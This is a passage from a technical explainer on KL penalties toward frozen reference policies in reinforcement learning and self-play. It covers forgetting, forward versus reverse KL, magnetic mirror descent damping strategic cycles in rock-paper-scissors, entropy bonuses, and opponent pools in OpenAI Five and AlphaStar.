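Training code cannot sum over every possible response from a language model, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan point to recent work showing that common ways of estimating and differentiating the KL term can give biased gradients, or even optimise an unintended objective.

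The penalty can also enter when the agent chooses a move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, simulates many continuations of a position and prefers moves that have high estimated values, that its policy network favours or that it has rarely tried. Grill and colleagues show that the share of simulations each move receives approximates the forward-KL optimum, with the network as the reference and

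$$\lambda=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N},$$

where N is the number of simulations, |A| the number of legal moves and c a constant. With 30 legal moves and c = 2, λ is about 0.18 after 50 simulations and 0.07 after 800, so a longer search relies less on the reference. In AlphaZero's own training this reference moves, because the network learns from the results of the search. It stays frozen when the search uses a fixed imitation network, as in the chess experiments of Jacob and colleagues.

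For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues built piKL-hedge, a search algorithm that uses the reverse penalty. It repeatedly samples moves for all the players and tracks Q(a), the average score that each of the agent's candidate moves a would have received. Over many rounds, its policy approaches a distribution proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

They also prove that the divergence of the final policy from the reference is at most about D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the rewards. In a single situation, this follows because the reference incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy's return must exceed the reference's by at least the penalty it incurs, and it cannot exceed it by more than D. The search changes no network parameters, so it cannot cause forgetting, and the penalty only limits how far the agent's moves depart from the reference's.

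### Situations the agent no longer visits

Over a whole game, the penalty is an average

$$\lambda\sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tau(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where d(s) is the share of the training data in which situation s occurs. The forward version has the same form. If the data come from the agent's current games, a situation that no longer arises has d(s) = 0, and the agent's behaviour there can change at no cost.

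In the earlier example, the policy decides whether to attack from the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with an old opponent's opening at (1, 1) and a new opponent's at (1, 0). Suppose the reference is a frozen copy with both weights at 1, and attacking the new opponent returns 1 less than holding back. The reverse-KL formula then lowers the attack score in the new opening by 1/λ. If the agent meets only the new opponent, only w₁ changes.

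| Penalty | w₁, w₂ | Attacks new opponent | Attacks old opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before training | 1, 1 | 73% | 88% |
| New opening only, λ = 0.5 | −1, 1 | 27% | 50% |
| New opening only, λ = 0.2 | −4, 1 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Both openings, λ = 0.2 | −4, 6 | 1.8% | 88% |

When the program computes the penalty only in the new opening, the penalty protects the old skill only by limiting how much the agent learns about the new opponent. When the program also computes it in the old opening, the agent learns the new response fully and keeps the old one. A real network may not be able to separate two situations this cleanly, but including the old opening at least adds a training signal for separating them.

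Wołczyk and colleagues tested the same forward KL penalty on two sets of situations. Kickstarting computes the penalty in situations that the learning agent reaches, while what they call behavioural cloning computes it in stored situations from the reference's training.

In NetHack, where the reference already played the early game reasonably well, kickstarting was the best method overall. The kickstarted agent scored over 10,000 points, while the reference scored about 5,000. But it struggled to keep its skill on the game's puzzle level, because its early games never reached it. The agent that trained on stored situations kept practising the puzzle, because those situations included it.

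In Montezuma's Revenge and the four-stage robot task, kickstarting failed completely, and the researchers left its scores out of their results. With stored situations, the agent's success in Room 7 stayed close to the reference's throughout training, and the robot completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

In these two tasks, kickstarting's penalty also pulled the agent toward the reference's behaviour in the early situations, where the reference had never trained and so was no use as a guide. Kickstarting therefore failed both because it did not protect behaviour in later situations and because it gave bad guidance in early ones. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

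Applying the penalty to stored situations requires access to old data and a judgement about where the reference is worth copying. Some methods for language models use a chosen set of anchor inputs instead. In self-play, a pool of old opponents should also help, because they lead the agent back into old situations, where the penalty can apply again.

An agent can lose coverage even when every task keeps appearing in training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied language models that train on a fixed set of problems. Training samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the group produces no gradient. A mastered problem therefore produces no gradient while other updates erode the skill, and once the model has stopped producing correct answers,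 it cannot recover them.

To isolate the effect of this shifting training data, the researchers collected the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained two fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them. They gave one copy the answers in their original order and the other the same answers shuffled. They measured forgetting as the gap between the model's best success rate on each problem during training and its final rate, averaged over test problems.

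The copy trained in the original order forgot more than the shuffled copy in all six combinations of model and subject. The largest difference was in programming with a small Llama model, where the gap was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training reduced forgetting in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points.

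The reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, so these results do not test one. But they show a weakness that a reverse KL penalty estimated from the model's own samples would share. Those samples contain none of the answers the model has stopped giving, so the penalty can only push probability away from the answers the model still gives.

### A mathematical analysis of forgetting under the two directions

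Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse forgetting in a model whose outputs form two bell-shaped clusters, one for old behaviour and one for new. The old cluster would ideally contain a share α of the outputs, and in the trained model it contains a share β. In the basic case, the model can represent both clusters exactly, so any forgetting comes from the training objective.

Their "forward KL" is the divergence from the new data to the model, which ordinary supervised training on new examples minimises, and not a penalty toward a frozen reference. If the old and new clusters do not overlap and the model already fits the new one, this divergence equals ln(1/(1 − β)), where β is the fraction of the model's outputs that are old. It falls from 0.69 at β = 0.5 to 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0. Training on new data alone therefore removes the old behaviour completely, although nothing in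 the data contradicts it.

Their reverse objective measures the divergence from the model to a target that includes the old cluster. Its minimum is at β = α, so the old behaviour survives. Training also hardly disturbs an old cluster that is already in the right place if the old and new clusters are far apart. The size of the disturbance depends on how often an output from one cluster could be mistaken for one from the other. When the clusters have equal shares, the probability of such a mistake is at most ½exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This bound is 30% at a distance of 2 and 0.02% at a distance of 8.

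This comparison changes both the direction of the divergence and whether its target includes the old behaviour. If 20% of the training data are old examples, the forward objective keeps exactly 20% of the old behaviour. A forward penalty toward a frozen reference resembles this case because the reference supplies the old behaviour, so the analysis is not an argument against forward penalties.

A reverse penalty toward a frozen reference can also be too weak. The paper examines an objective that strongly favours high-reward outputs and includes such a penalty. If the clusters overlap and the new one has higher reward, the old cluster's share drops to exactly zero unless λ exceeds a threshold. If they don't overlap, any positive λ preserves some of the old cluster. This is because the divergence falls at an infinite rate as the old cluster's share first rises from zero, so restoring a tiny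 share always improves the objective. With overlap, that rate is finite, and if λ is too small, the reduction in the penalty does not make up for the lost reward.

Sampling can also miss old behaviour that has become rare. If it makes up 0.1% of a model's outputs, 77% of batches of 256 samples contain none of it. Drawing 5% of each batch from stored old outputs cuts that share to about two in a million, and reweighting the samples leaves the average gradient unchanged.

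These theorems cover simple distributions with a fixed target or reward. In self-play, the returns change with the opponents, so the optimum moves during training even though the reference stays fixed. The theorems explain how an objective can cause forgetting, but they do not predict how much a game-playing agent will forget.

### Strategies the reference never had

A frozen reference cannot supply a behaviour that it lacks. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove this for a training method whose target is the reverse-KL optimum. Without overlap, the method can only change the shares of behaviours already in the reference, so a share of zero stays at zero whatever the reward. The same follows from the one-situation formula, where τ(a) = 0 makes π*(a) = 0. Forward KL lets an agent use actions that the reference never plays, but it guarantees them no minimum probability, so it does nothing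 to retain them.

The penalty can speed up the loss of a strategy that the agent learned after the reference was frozen. Suppose the reference plays an opening 0.1% of the time, and self-play discovers that it is strong, so the agent comes to play it in 90% of games. The opponents then adapt until every opening has the same expected return. All the advantages are now zero, so ordinary policy-gradient training no longer pushes the agent toward any opening. But the optimum under either penalty is now the reference, so the penalty draws the agent back toward playing the opening 0.1% of the time. If a later opponent is weak against this opening, the agent will rarely try it.

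### Penalties toward several references

A second reference, frozen after the agent has learned the opening, could supply what the first lacks. The effect of using both depends on the direction of the penalties. Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, derive the exact optimum for each direction, with weights αᵢ that sum to one. For reverse KL,

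$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau_i)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,g)-\ln F,\qquad g(a)=\frac{1}{F}\prod_i \tau_i(a)^{\alpha_i}.$$

The combined penalty acts like a single penalty toward g, the normalised geometric mean of the references, because F, the number that makes g sum to one, does not depend on π. Two reverse penalties of strength 0.1 each are equivalent to one of strength 0.2 toward the equally weighted g. Forward penalties combine into a single penalty toward the arithmetic mixture, Σαᵢτᵢ(a).

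The two averages can be very different:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0999 |
| Second reference | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.0999 |
| Geometric mean, normalised | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Each reference strongly favours a different action, but the geometric mean puts 84% of its probability on a third action that neither favours. Before normalisation, the first two actions each get √(0.9 × 0.0001), or about 0.0095, while the third gets 0.0999. Reverse KL heavily penalises any action that either reference almost never plays, so it favours one that both play occasionally. If the actions are openings, reverse penalties toward two specialists push the agent toward an opening in which neither specialist has much experience.

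Aminian and colleagues note that the geometric mean includes only responses that have some probability under every reference, while the mixture includes any response that has some probability under at least one. If two references have no action in common, the reverse KL penalty is infinite for every policy.

The mixture keeps both references' favourite moves but mixes them separately in each situation, so an agent that follows it may begin one reference's plan and switch to the other's a few moves later. If the references disagree at ten decisions in a row and the agent chooses between them evenly each time, it follows one plan throughout in only 0.2% of games. In practice, the first moves may lead to positions where only one plan makes sense, but the mixture still includes the other reference's probabilities there, and that reference may have had little training in such positions.

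### Similar moves can give different results

The penalty limits changes in action probabilities at each decision, but a win usually depends on many decisions. Suppose a defence takes 40 correct moves in a row. If the reference plays each with probability 0.99, it succeeds 67% of the time. If the agent's probability falls to 0.95 per move, it succeeds only 13% of the time, yet the reverse KL is only 0.04 per move, which lowers the objective by 0.004 when λ = 0.1.

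An agent's results can also improve while its moves stay close to the reference's. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues' piKL-hedge agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as accurately as its imitation-learned reference. Against six copies of that reference, it scored about 1.4 times as much as the reference would have in its place.

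## How a fixed reference damps strategic cycles

In rock-paper-scissors, two players who keep adapting to each other circle the equilibrium. A penalty toward a fixed policy can let them settle, though usually on a policy that a good opponent can exploit.

### Why the learners circle

Mirror descent is a standard learning rule for games. In its most common form, also called multiplicative weights, the learner multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's return, then rescales:

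$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta Q_t(a)}.$$

Here Q_t(a) is the expected return from action a against the current opponent, and η is the step size. Suppose a learner plays a copy of itself, starts from the rock-favouring policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and uses η = 1:

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.023 |
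| 9 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.011 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

The learner cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, as in the disc game, and its policy gets more extreme as it does.

The last column shows why the policy drifts outward. The product of the three probabilities is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/27, or about 0.037. The three returns add up to zero, so multiplying each probability by its factor e^{ηQ(a)} leaves the product unchanged. The rescaling then divides each probability by Σπ(a)e^{ηQ(a)}. This sum is at least 1, because the learner's average return against its own copy is zero and the exponential function curves upward, so the rescaling can only lower the product or leave it unchanged.

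Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. Near the equilibrium, a lap takes about 109 updates with η = 0.1 and increases the learner's distance from the equilibrium by 20%. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 1,090 updates and increases the distance by 1.8%. In the limit of continuous time, the learner follows a closed loop.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves the continuous-time result for a wide family of learning rules. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. For discrete steps, *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that multiplicative weights drifts to the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero. That paper's own stronger theorem does not apply to classical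 rock-paper-scissors, but the product argument does. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) extends the boundary result to step sizes that shrink over time, so lowering the learning rate does not always prevent this drift.

Not every game has this problem. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that their learners can converge when the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Even in rock-paper-scissors, the average policy over a continuous-time run approaches the equilibrium. But Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) point out in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that averaging the policies of many neural networks is hard. Most training runs deliver the latest policy rather than an average.

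### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced magnetic mirror descent, which adds a fixed reference, the magnet, to mirror descent. Each update chooses

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\left\{\sum_a \pi(a)Q_t(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\right\}.$$

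The term with π_t limits the size of the step. It vanishes whenever the policy stops changing, whatever that policy is, so it doesn't affect where the learner settles. The term with τ does affect this, because it applies at every update as long as the learner is away from the magnet. If λ = 0, the term with τ drops out and the formula reduces to ordinary mirror descent, which circles.

The solution is

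$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \left[\pi_t(a)\,\tau(a)^{\lambda\eta}\,e^{\eta Q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\lambda\eta)}.$$

The exponent 1/(1 + λη) damps the cycle. Ordinary mirror descent weights the returns from all updates equally, so the learner keeps reacting to policies that its opponent has abandoned. With the magnet, the weight of each past return shrinks by a factor of 1 + λη at every update. If λ = 0.5 and η = 1, a return from ten updates ago has less than 2% of its original weight.

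This example uses the same start and step size as the table, with τ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and λ = 0.5. After 4 updates the policy is (0.48, 0.37, 0.15), and after 14 it reaches (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) and stays there.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues study learners that also have a regularisation term but still cycle. That term does not grow as past returns accumulate, so its influence fades. In piKL-hedge, the Diplomacy search algorithm of Jacob and colleagues, the weight on the reference grows with the number of rounds, so it keeps pace with the returns.

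### Why the latest policy settles

Perolat and colleagues analyse the pull in continuous time. Let π* be the penalised equilibrium, the pair of policies from which neither player can improve its own return minus its own penalty. Let D be the sum, over the two players, of KL(π*‖π). In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, D never changes, which is why the path is a closed loop. With a penalty,

$$\frac{dD}{dt}\le-\lambda D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D(t)\le D(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

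The remaining divergence halves at least once every 0.69/λ units of time. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games and some games with more players, such as networks in which every pair plays a zero-sum game. It does not cover Diplomacy or driving, because their players share some interests.

With discrete steps, a weak pull toward the reference may not damp the cycle. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, with a uniform reference and η = 0.1, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by 59% per lap if λ = 0.1 and by 4% if λ = 0.02, but grows by 8% if λ = 0.01.

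Sokota and colleagues prove that magnetic mirror descent converges if η is at most λ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value, which is 1 in rock-paper-scissors. Each update then multiplies the divergence D by at most 1/(1 + λη). At the largest step size the theorem allows, D halves within about 3 updates if λ = 0.5, 70 if λ = 0.1 and 6,900 if λ = 0.01. The run above converged with a larger step size, η = 1 at λ = 0.5, so the condition is not necessary.

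The theorem also assumes a two-player zero-sum game in which both players update at once and know the exact expected return of every action. For games with several moves, the proof applies to strategies written as probabilities of whole sequences of a player's own moves. Reinforcement learning usually updates the action probabilities in each situation separately, and the researchers have no convergence guarantee for that version. They observed it converging in four small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, when they used lookup tables and exact returns.

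The evidence with neural networks is also observational. The researchers trained agents by self-play on tic-tac-toe and a 3×3 version of Hex, with the opponent's moves hidden in both games. They estimated each agent's exploitability by training a second agent for 10 million steps to beat it. As self-play training went from 1 million to 10 million steps, estimated exploitability fell for magnetic mirror descent, but not reliably for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Magnetic mirror descent also won the head-to-head matches. But the researchers tuned its penalty strength and step size while leaving the other algorithms at their default settings, so some of its advantage may come from tuning.

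Optimistic algorithms cancel the circling without a reference by giving extra weight to the latest returns. However, real training estimates returns from sampled games, which adds noise. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, cite experiments in which optimistic multiplicative weights went back to orbiting the equilibrium once the returns were noisy. A penalty toward a fixed policy still brought learners close to an approximate equilibrium. This is a practical reason to prefer a reference when returns come from samples.

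### The settled policy can be exploited

In the example with τ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and λ = 0.5, the learner settles on (0.449, 0.367, 0.184). Against an opponent with the same policy, rock returns −0.183, paper 0.265 and scissors −0.082. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(Q/λ) gives 0.415, 0.340 and 0.170, and rescaling these recovers the learner's policy. An unpenalised opponent who always plays paper wins 0.265 per game against the learner.

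The learner doesn't switch to always playing paper against its copy, even though that could earn the same 0.265. The switch would raise KL(π‖τ) from 0.08 to 1.61, which would add 0.77 to the penalty at this strength.

Lowering λ reduces the loss and slows the damping:

| λ | Penalised equilibrium | Paper wins per game | Bound λβ | Time to halve the divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.54, 0.30, 0.16) | 0.38 | 1.61 | 0.7 |
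| 0.5 | (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | (0.34, 0.37, 0.29) | 0.05 | 0.16 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | (0.333, 0.337, 0.330) | 0.004 | 0.016 | 69 |

The equilibrium approaches (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) as λ falls, but not in a straight line. At λ = 0.1 the learner plays paper most often, even though the reference favours rock, because each player counters the other's tendency to play rock. Even at λ = 1 the policy is slightly harder to exploit than the reference, against which paper wins 0.4 per game on average.

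The fourth column is a bound from Jacob and colleagues. They prove that when both players use piKL-hedge in a two-player zero-sum game with a single round, their average policies approach a pair from which neither player can gain more than λβ by deviating. If the players have different penalties or references, the larger of the two products applies. The second factor is

$$\beta=\max_a \ln\frac{1}{\tau(a)},$$

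which depends only on the action that the reference plays least often. In the example that probability is 0.2, so β = ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

At a penalised equilibrium, no deviation can raise a player's return by more than it raises the player's penalty. The penalty is at most λβ, reached when a player always plays the reference's least likely action, so the gain in return cannot exceed λβ. This argument uses only the equilibrium property, so it also applies to the point where magnetic mirror descent converges.

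The factor λ makes the bound proportional to the penalty strength, so λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the game's rewards. The factor β grows slowly as the reference plays actions more rarely. It is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 6.9 for a probability of 0.001. If the reference never plays an action, β is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. For a uniform reference over k actions, β is ln k. Jacob and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with Colonel Blotto, in which players divide 10 coins among 3 fields and the player with more coins on a field wins it. The coins can be divided in 66 ways, so a uniform reference gives a β of about 4.2. As λ rises, the policy moves toward the reference and becomes more exploitable.

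In the rock-paper-scissors example, the true loss is about a third of the bound or less, so the bound is useful for ruling out a large loss but not for predicting how large the loss will be. It also guarantees nothing about the same researchers' experiments in human-like Diplomacy, which has seven players.

A fixed penalty shifts the equilibrium except in special cases, such as when the reference is already an equilibrium. Abe and colleagues observe that nobody can normally find such a reference in advance, so they replace the reference with the latest policy at intervals. They trace this idea to Perolat and colleagues, and it also underlies Regularised Nash Dynamics.

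### An entropy bonus is a pull toward the uniform policy

Many training algorithms have no explicit reference policy but reward the agent for keeping its choices varied. The usual measure of variety is entropy, H(π) = −Σπ(a) ln π(a). With k legal actions and u the uniform policy,

$$H(\pi)=\ln k-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u).$$

An entropy bonus of λH(π) has the same effect as a reverse KL penalty of strength λ toward u, the uniform policy over k actions, because the two terms differ only by λ ln k, which does not depend on π. The uniform policy is a frozen reference that requires no training or data.

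*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) combines an entropy bonus, weighted by λ, with a KL term toward the current policy, weighted by 1/η. The resulting algorithm, KLENT, has the same update rule as magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet.

The rule provably converges in single-round games if λ(λ + 2/η) is greater than a quarter of the square of the payoff matrix's spectral norm, a measure of the matrix's size. In matching pennies, a two-action relative of rock-paper-scissors, this threshold is 1. In a simulation with η = 1, the policies settled at λ = 0.5, where the expression equals 1.25, but kept oscillating at λ = 0.3, where it equals 0.69. The condition allows more settings than Sokota and colleagues' condition, but it guarantees convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium.

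The researchers then trained neural networks on five board games, with λ = 0.03 and 1/η = 0.1 throughout. These values would be far too small for matching pennies, where they give 0.007. But in the board games the players take turns and see the whole board, so only one player decides at each position. The researchers have a separate proof for such games of limited length, again for an idealised learner. The values of final positions are fixed, so the policy settles there first and then in earlier positions, one move back at a time.

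KLENT does not search ahead during training, unlike AlphaZero. Averaged over the five games, it needed 75 million simulator evaluations to win half its games against fixed, pretrained opponents. Gumbel AlphaZero, a version of AlphaZero designed to need fewer simulations, took 300 million. The researchers also compared agents after 800 million evaluations, this time letting every player search during the test matches:

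| Game | Average number of legal moves | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 7.5 | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| Gardner Chess | 9.5 | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9×9 Go | 42.3 | 7% | 37% | 89% |
| Hex | 90.6 | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Othello | 8.0 | 51% | 47% | 55% |

KLENT's lead is largest in Go and Hex, which have the most legal moves and where search takes the most computation. Much of the fourfold gain therefore probably comes from leaving out the search, and the two regularisation terms alone can't account for it. On full-sized Go, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero. The researchers caution that these results don't show which method would be stronger with unlimited computing power.

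In ablations that removed one component at a time, removing the KL term made the policy change more abruptly between updates and worsened performance, with a large gap in 9×9 Go. Removing the entropy bonus made performance much worse in all five games. In Animal Shogi, the win rate without the bonus rose to 75% and then declined, while the policy's entropy dropped almost to zero.

That decline is forgetting in the strict sense, because the opponent was the same fixed program throughout. The KL term toward the current policy was still active, so limiting the size of each update did not prevent it. The researchers attribute the decline to a lack of exploration, since a nearly deterministic agent stops trying alternatives and meets few new positions. The experiment does not show whether the bonus helps by sustaining exploration or by damping cycles between the two sides.

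The uniform policy contains no learned strategy for the agent to return to. In a position with 30 legal moves, it gives the correct move in a long defence a probability of 1/30, while a snapshot that plays the defence might give it 0.99. If all moves in that position come to earn the same return, the entropy bonus pulls the agent toward random moves, whereas a KL penalty toward the snapshot would pull it toward the defence.

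### Convergence and memory

Once a learner has settled, its results against any given opponent stop changing. It no longer beats rock at one point in training and loses to it a few updates later. But for the learners covered by the convergence theorem, the final policy depends only on the game, the reference and λ, so what they knew at the start has no effect on it.

Suppose a learner starts by playing scissors almost all the time, which earns nearly 1 per game against an opponent who always plays paper. With τ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and λ = 0.5, it converges to a policy that loses 0.27 per game to that opponent, and further training will not restore its ability to win. A learner that starts with rock converges to the same policy.

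The convergence proofs also do not cover forgetting caused by shared parameters, because they assume the learner can set each action probability separately.

The learner keeps a particular answer only if the reference contains it. If the reference favours scissors instead, with τ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and the same λ, the learner settles on (0.37, 0.18, 0.45). The damping guarantee is the same, but the learner now wins about 0.08 per game against the paper player.

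## League training with old opponents and a frozen imitation policy

Playing against old opponents can preserve strategies that a frozen reference never had, but it takes up training games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, combined old opponents with a KL penalty toward a frozen imitation policy, and it is still the best-documented case of such a penalty in a large self-play run.

### Replaying old opponents

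Fictitious self-play draws opponents uniformly from the agent's whole history. With 500 snapshots in the pool, the agent plays each one in only 0.2% of its games, and many are too weak for it to learn anything from them. A game against a frozen opponent also yields training data from only one side, while a game between two copies of the learner can yield it from both.

One way to save games is to drop the oldest versions. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated robots to wrestle in a ring, where each tries to knock the other over or push it out. They varied δ, the parameter that sets how far back the draw of opponents reaches, for two bodies, a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged "ant". Then they matched agents with different values of δ against each other at the same stage of training. These are each agent's average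 win rates against its three rivals:

| Opponents in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Newest fifth of the history (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| Newest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Many bouts ended in draws, so the win rates average less than 50%. Training on the latest version alone came last for both bodies, although three of the four ant results are nearly equal. The best window differed between the ant and the humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an ant moving at random is still a decent opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and its opponent learns nothing from it. The harm from replaying the whole history therefore depends on how bad the early versions are.

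This experiment measures strength against rivals, not retention of old skills, because no agent played against its own earlier versions. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment of Hernandez and colleagues, the agent that trained against the newer half of its past versions lost to versions slightly older than those. If the humanoid behaved the same way, the window that made it strongest against rivals would also have let it forget how to beat its older versions.

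OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2, trained against old opponents less often. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were meant to prevent forgetting, which the researchers call "strategy collapse".

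The program gives each past version i a score q_i and draws it with probability p_i, proportional to exp(q_i). A new snapshot joins every ten iterations with a score equal to the highest in the pool. When the current agent beats an old version, the program lowers that version's score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. When the old version wins, its score stays the same.

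Dividing by p_i corrects for how often the agent meets each opponent. If the agent wins a share w_i of its games against version i, each game against a past version lowers q_i by an average of p_i × w_i × η/(N p_i). The p_i cancels, leaving ηw_i/N, so the only difference between versions is the agent's win rate. Suppose the pool stays fixed at 100 versions for 100,000 games against past versions. A version that the agent beats 90% of the time loses 9 points and one that it beats half the time loses 5, so the program then draws the second about 55 times as often as the first.

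Scores never rise, so an opponent that the agent has forgotten how to beat regains its share of games only as the other scores fall. If the weaker version in this example suddenly began to win every game, it would take another 80,000 games for the two scores to become equal. The rule reduces the number of games spent on opponents the agent already beats reliably, but it reacts slowly to forgetting.

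OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It learned without any records of human play. Its only reference policy was the uniform one implied by an entropy bonus, and much of the variety in its training games came from random changes to the characters, their equipment and the starting conditions. Top-level play in a game of this size therefore doesn't require an imitation policy. The 80/20 split worked but was not necessarily optimal, since Berner and colleagues say that they set many details, some of them large, without fully testing the alternatives.

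### AlphaStar's imitation policy

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of them before it learns whether it has won. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give an example of why self-play alone struggles in this game. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, and random exploration will almost never find the long sequence of actions needed to use them well.

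AlphaStar got those sequences from human games. The researchers trained a network to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. They wanted variety more than strength. The resulting policies could build every unit in the game and were rated, on average, above 84% of human players.

Every agent in AlphaStar's training began as a copy of the imitation policy for its race, one of the game's three factions. Throughout training, the loss included a KL penalty toward that frozen policy and an entropy bonus.

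Training also used human data through a strategy statistic, z, which summarises one recorded game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network takes z as an input, so one network can represent many human strategies and play a particular one when given the matching z. In some training games, the program gave a main agent a z from the human records and extra reward for following it. The reward for the opening depended on the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the requested one.

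The statistic z probably makes up for two weaknesses of the penalty. The reward for z depends on the whole plan, not single decisions, and requesting a strategy takes the agent back to situations it would otherwise have stopped visiting.

DeepMind has described the penalty's purpose in two ways. According to its results announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), imitation techniques prevented the agent from forgetting during training. These included distillation, which trains one network to match another's outputs. The research paper presents the same penalty as a way to aid exploration and preserve strategic diversity. These aims overlap, but an agent can keep exploring human strategies and still lose to a snapshot it used to beat.

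### Choosing opponents by win rate

AlphaStar's opponent pool is the league. To spend fewer games on players that the agent already beat almost every time, Vinyals and colleagues introduced prioritised fictitious self-play. It draws opponent B from a set C of candidates with probability

$$P(B)=\frac{f\big(w(B)\big)}{\sum_{C'\in C} f\big(w(C')\big)},$$

where w(B) is the learner's probability of beating B. The usual weighting is f(w) = (1 − w)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, more so as p grows. An alternative, f(w) = w(1 − w), favours opponents near the learner's own level. With four candidates and p = 2, an illustrative value, the shares of games are:

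| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Uniform draw | Hardest first | Near own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 76% | 21% |

The difference matters most when only one opponent exploits a weakness in the learner. Suppose the learner beats 99 opponents 90% of the time and one opponent 10% of the time. A uniform draw gives that opponent 1% of the games, so the learner can keep a high average win rate without improving against it. The hardest-first rule gives it 45%. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a move from maximising the average result toward maximising the worst one.

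Under this rule, an opponent that the learner always beats gets no games, so the learner could forget how to beat it. AlphaStar avoided this by using machines dedicated to evaluation matches to continually update its estimates of how each agent did against every player in the league. If the learner began losing to an old opponent, the estimate changed and that opponent came back into training. OpenAI Five's scores change only through training games.

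The main agents, one for each race, split their training games as follows:

| Share of games | Opponents |
|---|---|
| 35% | The current main agents |
| 50% | All past players in the league, by the prioritised rule |
| 15% | Past main agents that the learner can no longer beat, and past main exploiters, by the prioritised rule |

AlphaStar reserved the last 15% of games for correcting forgetting that had already happened, and used them for self-play when there were no forgotten players or strong exploiters.

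### Exploiters that restart from the imitation policy

A main agent's own history contains only the strategies it has tried, so the league also trained exploiters to find other strategies and expose weaknesses.

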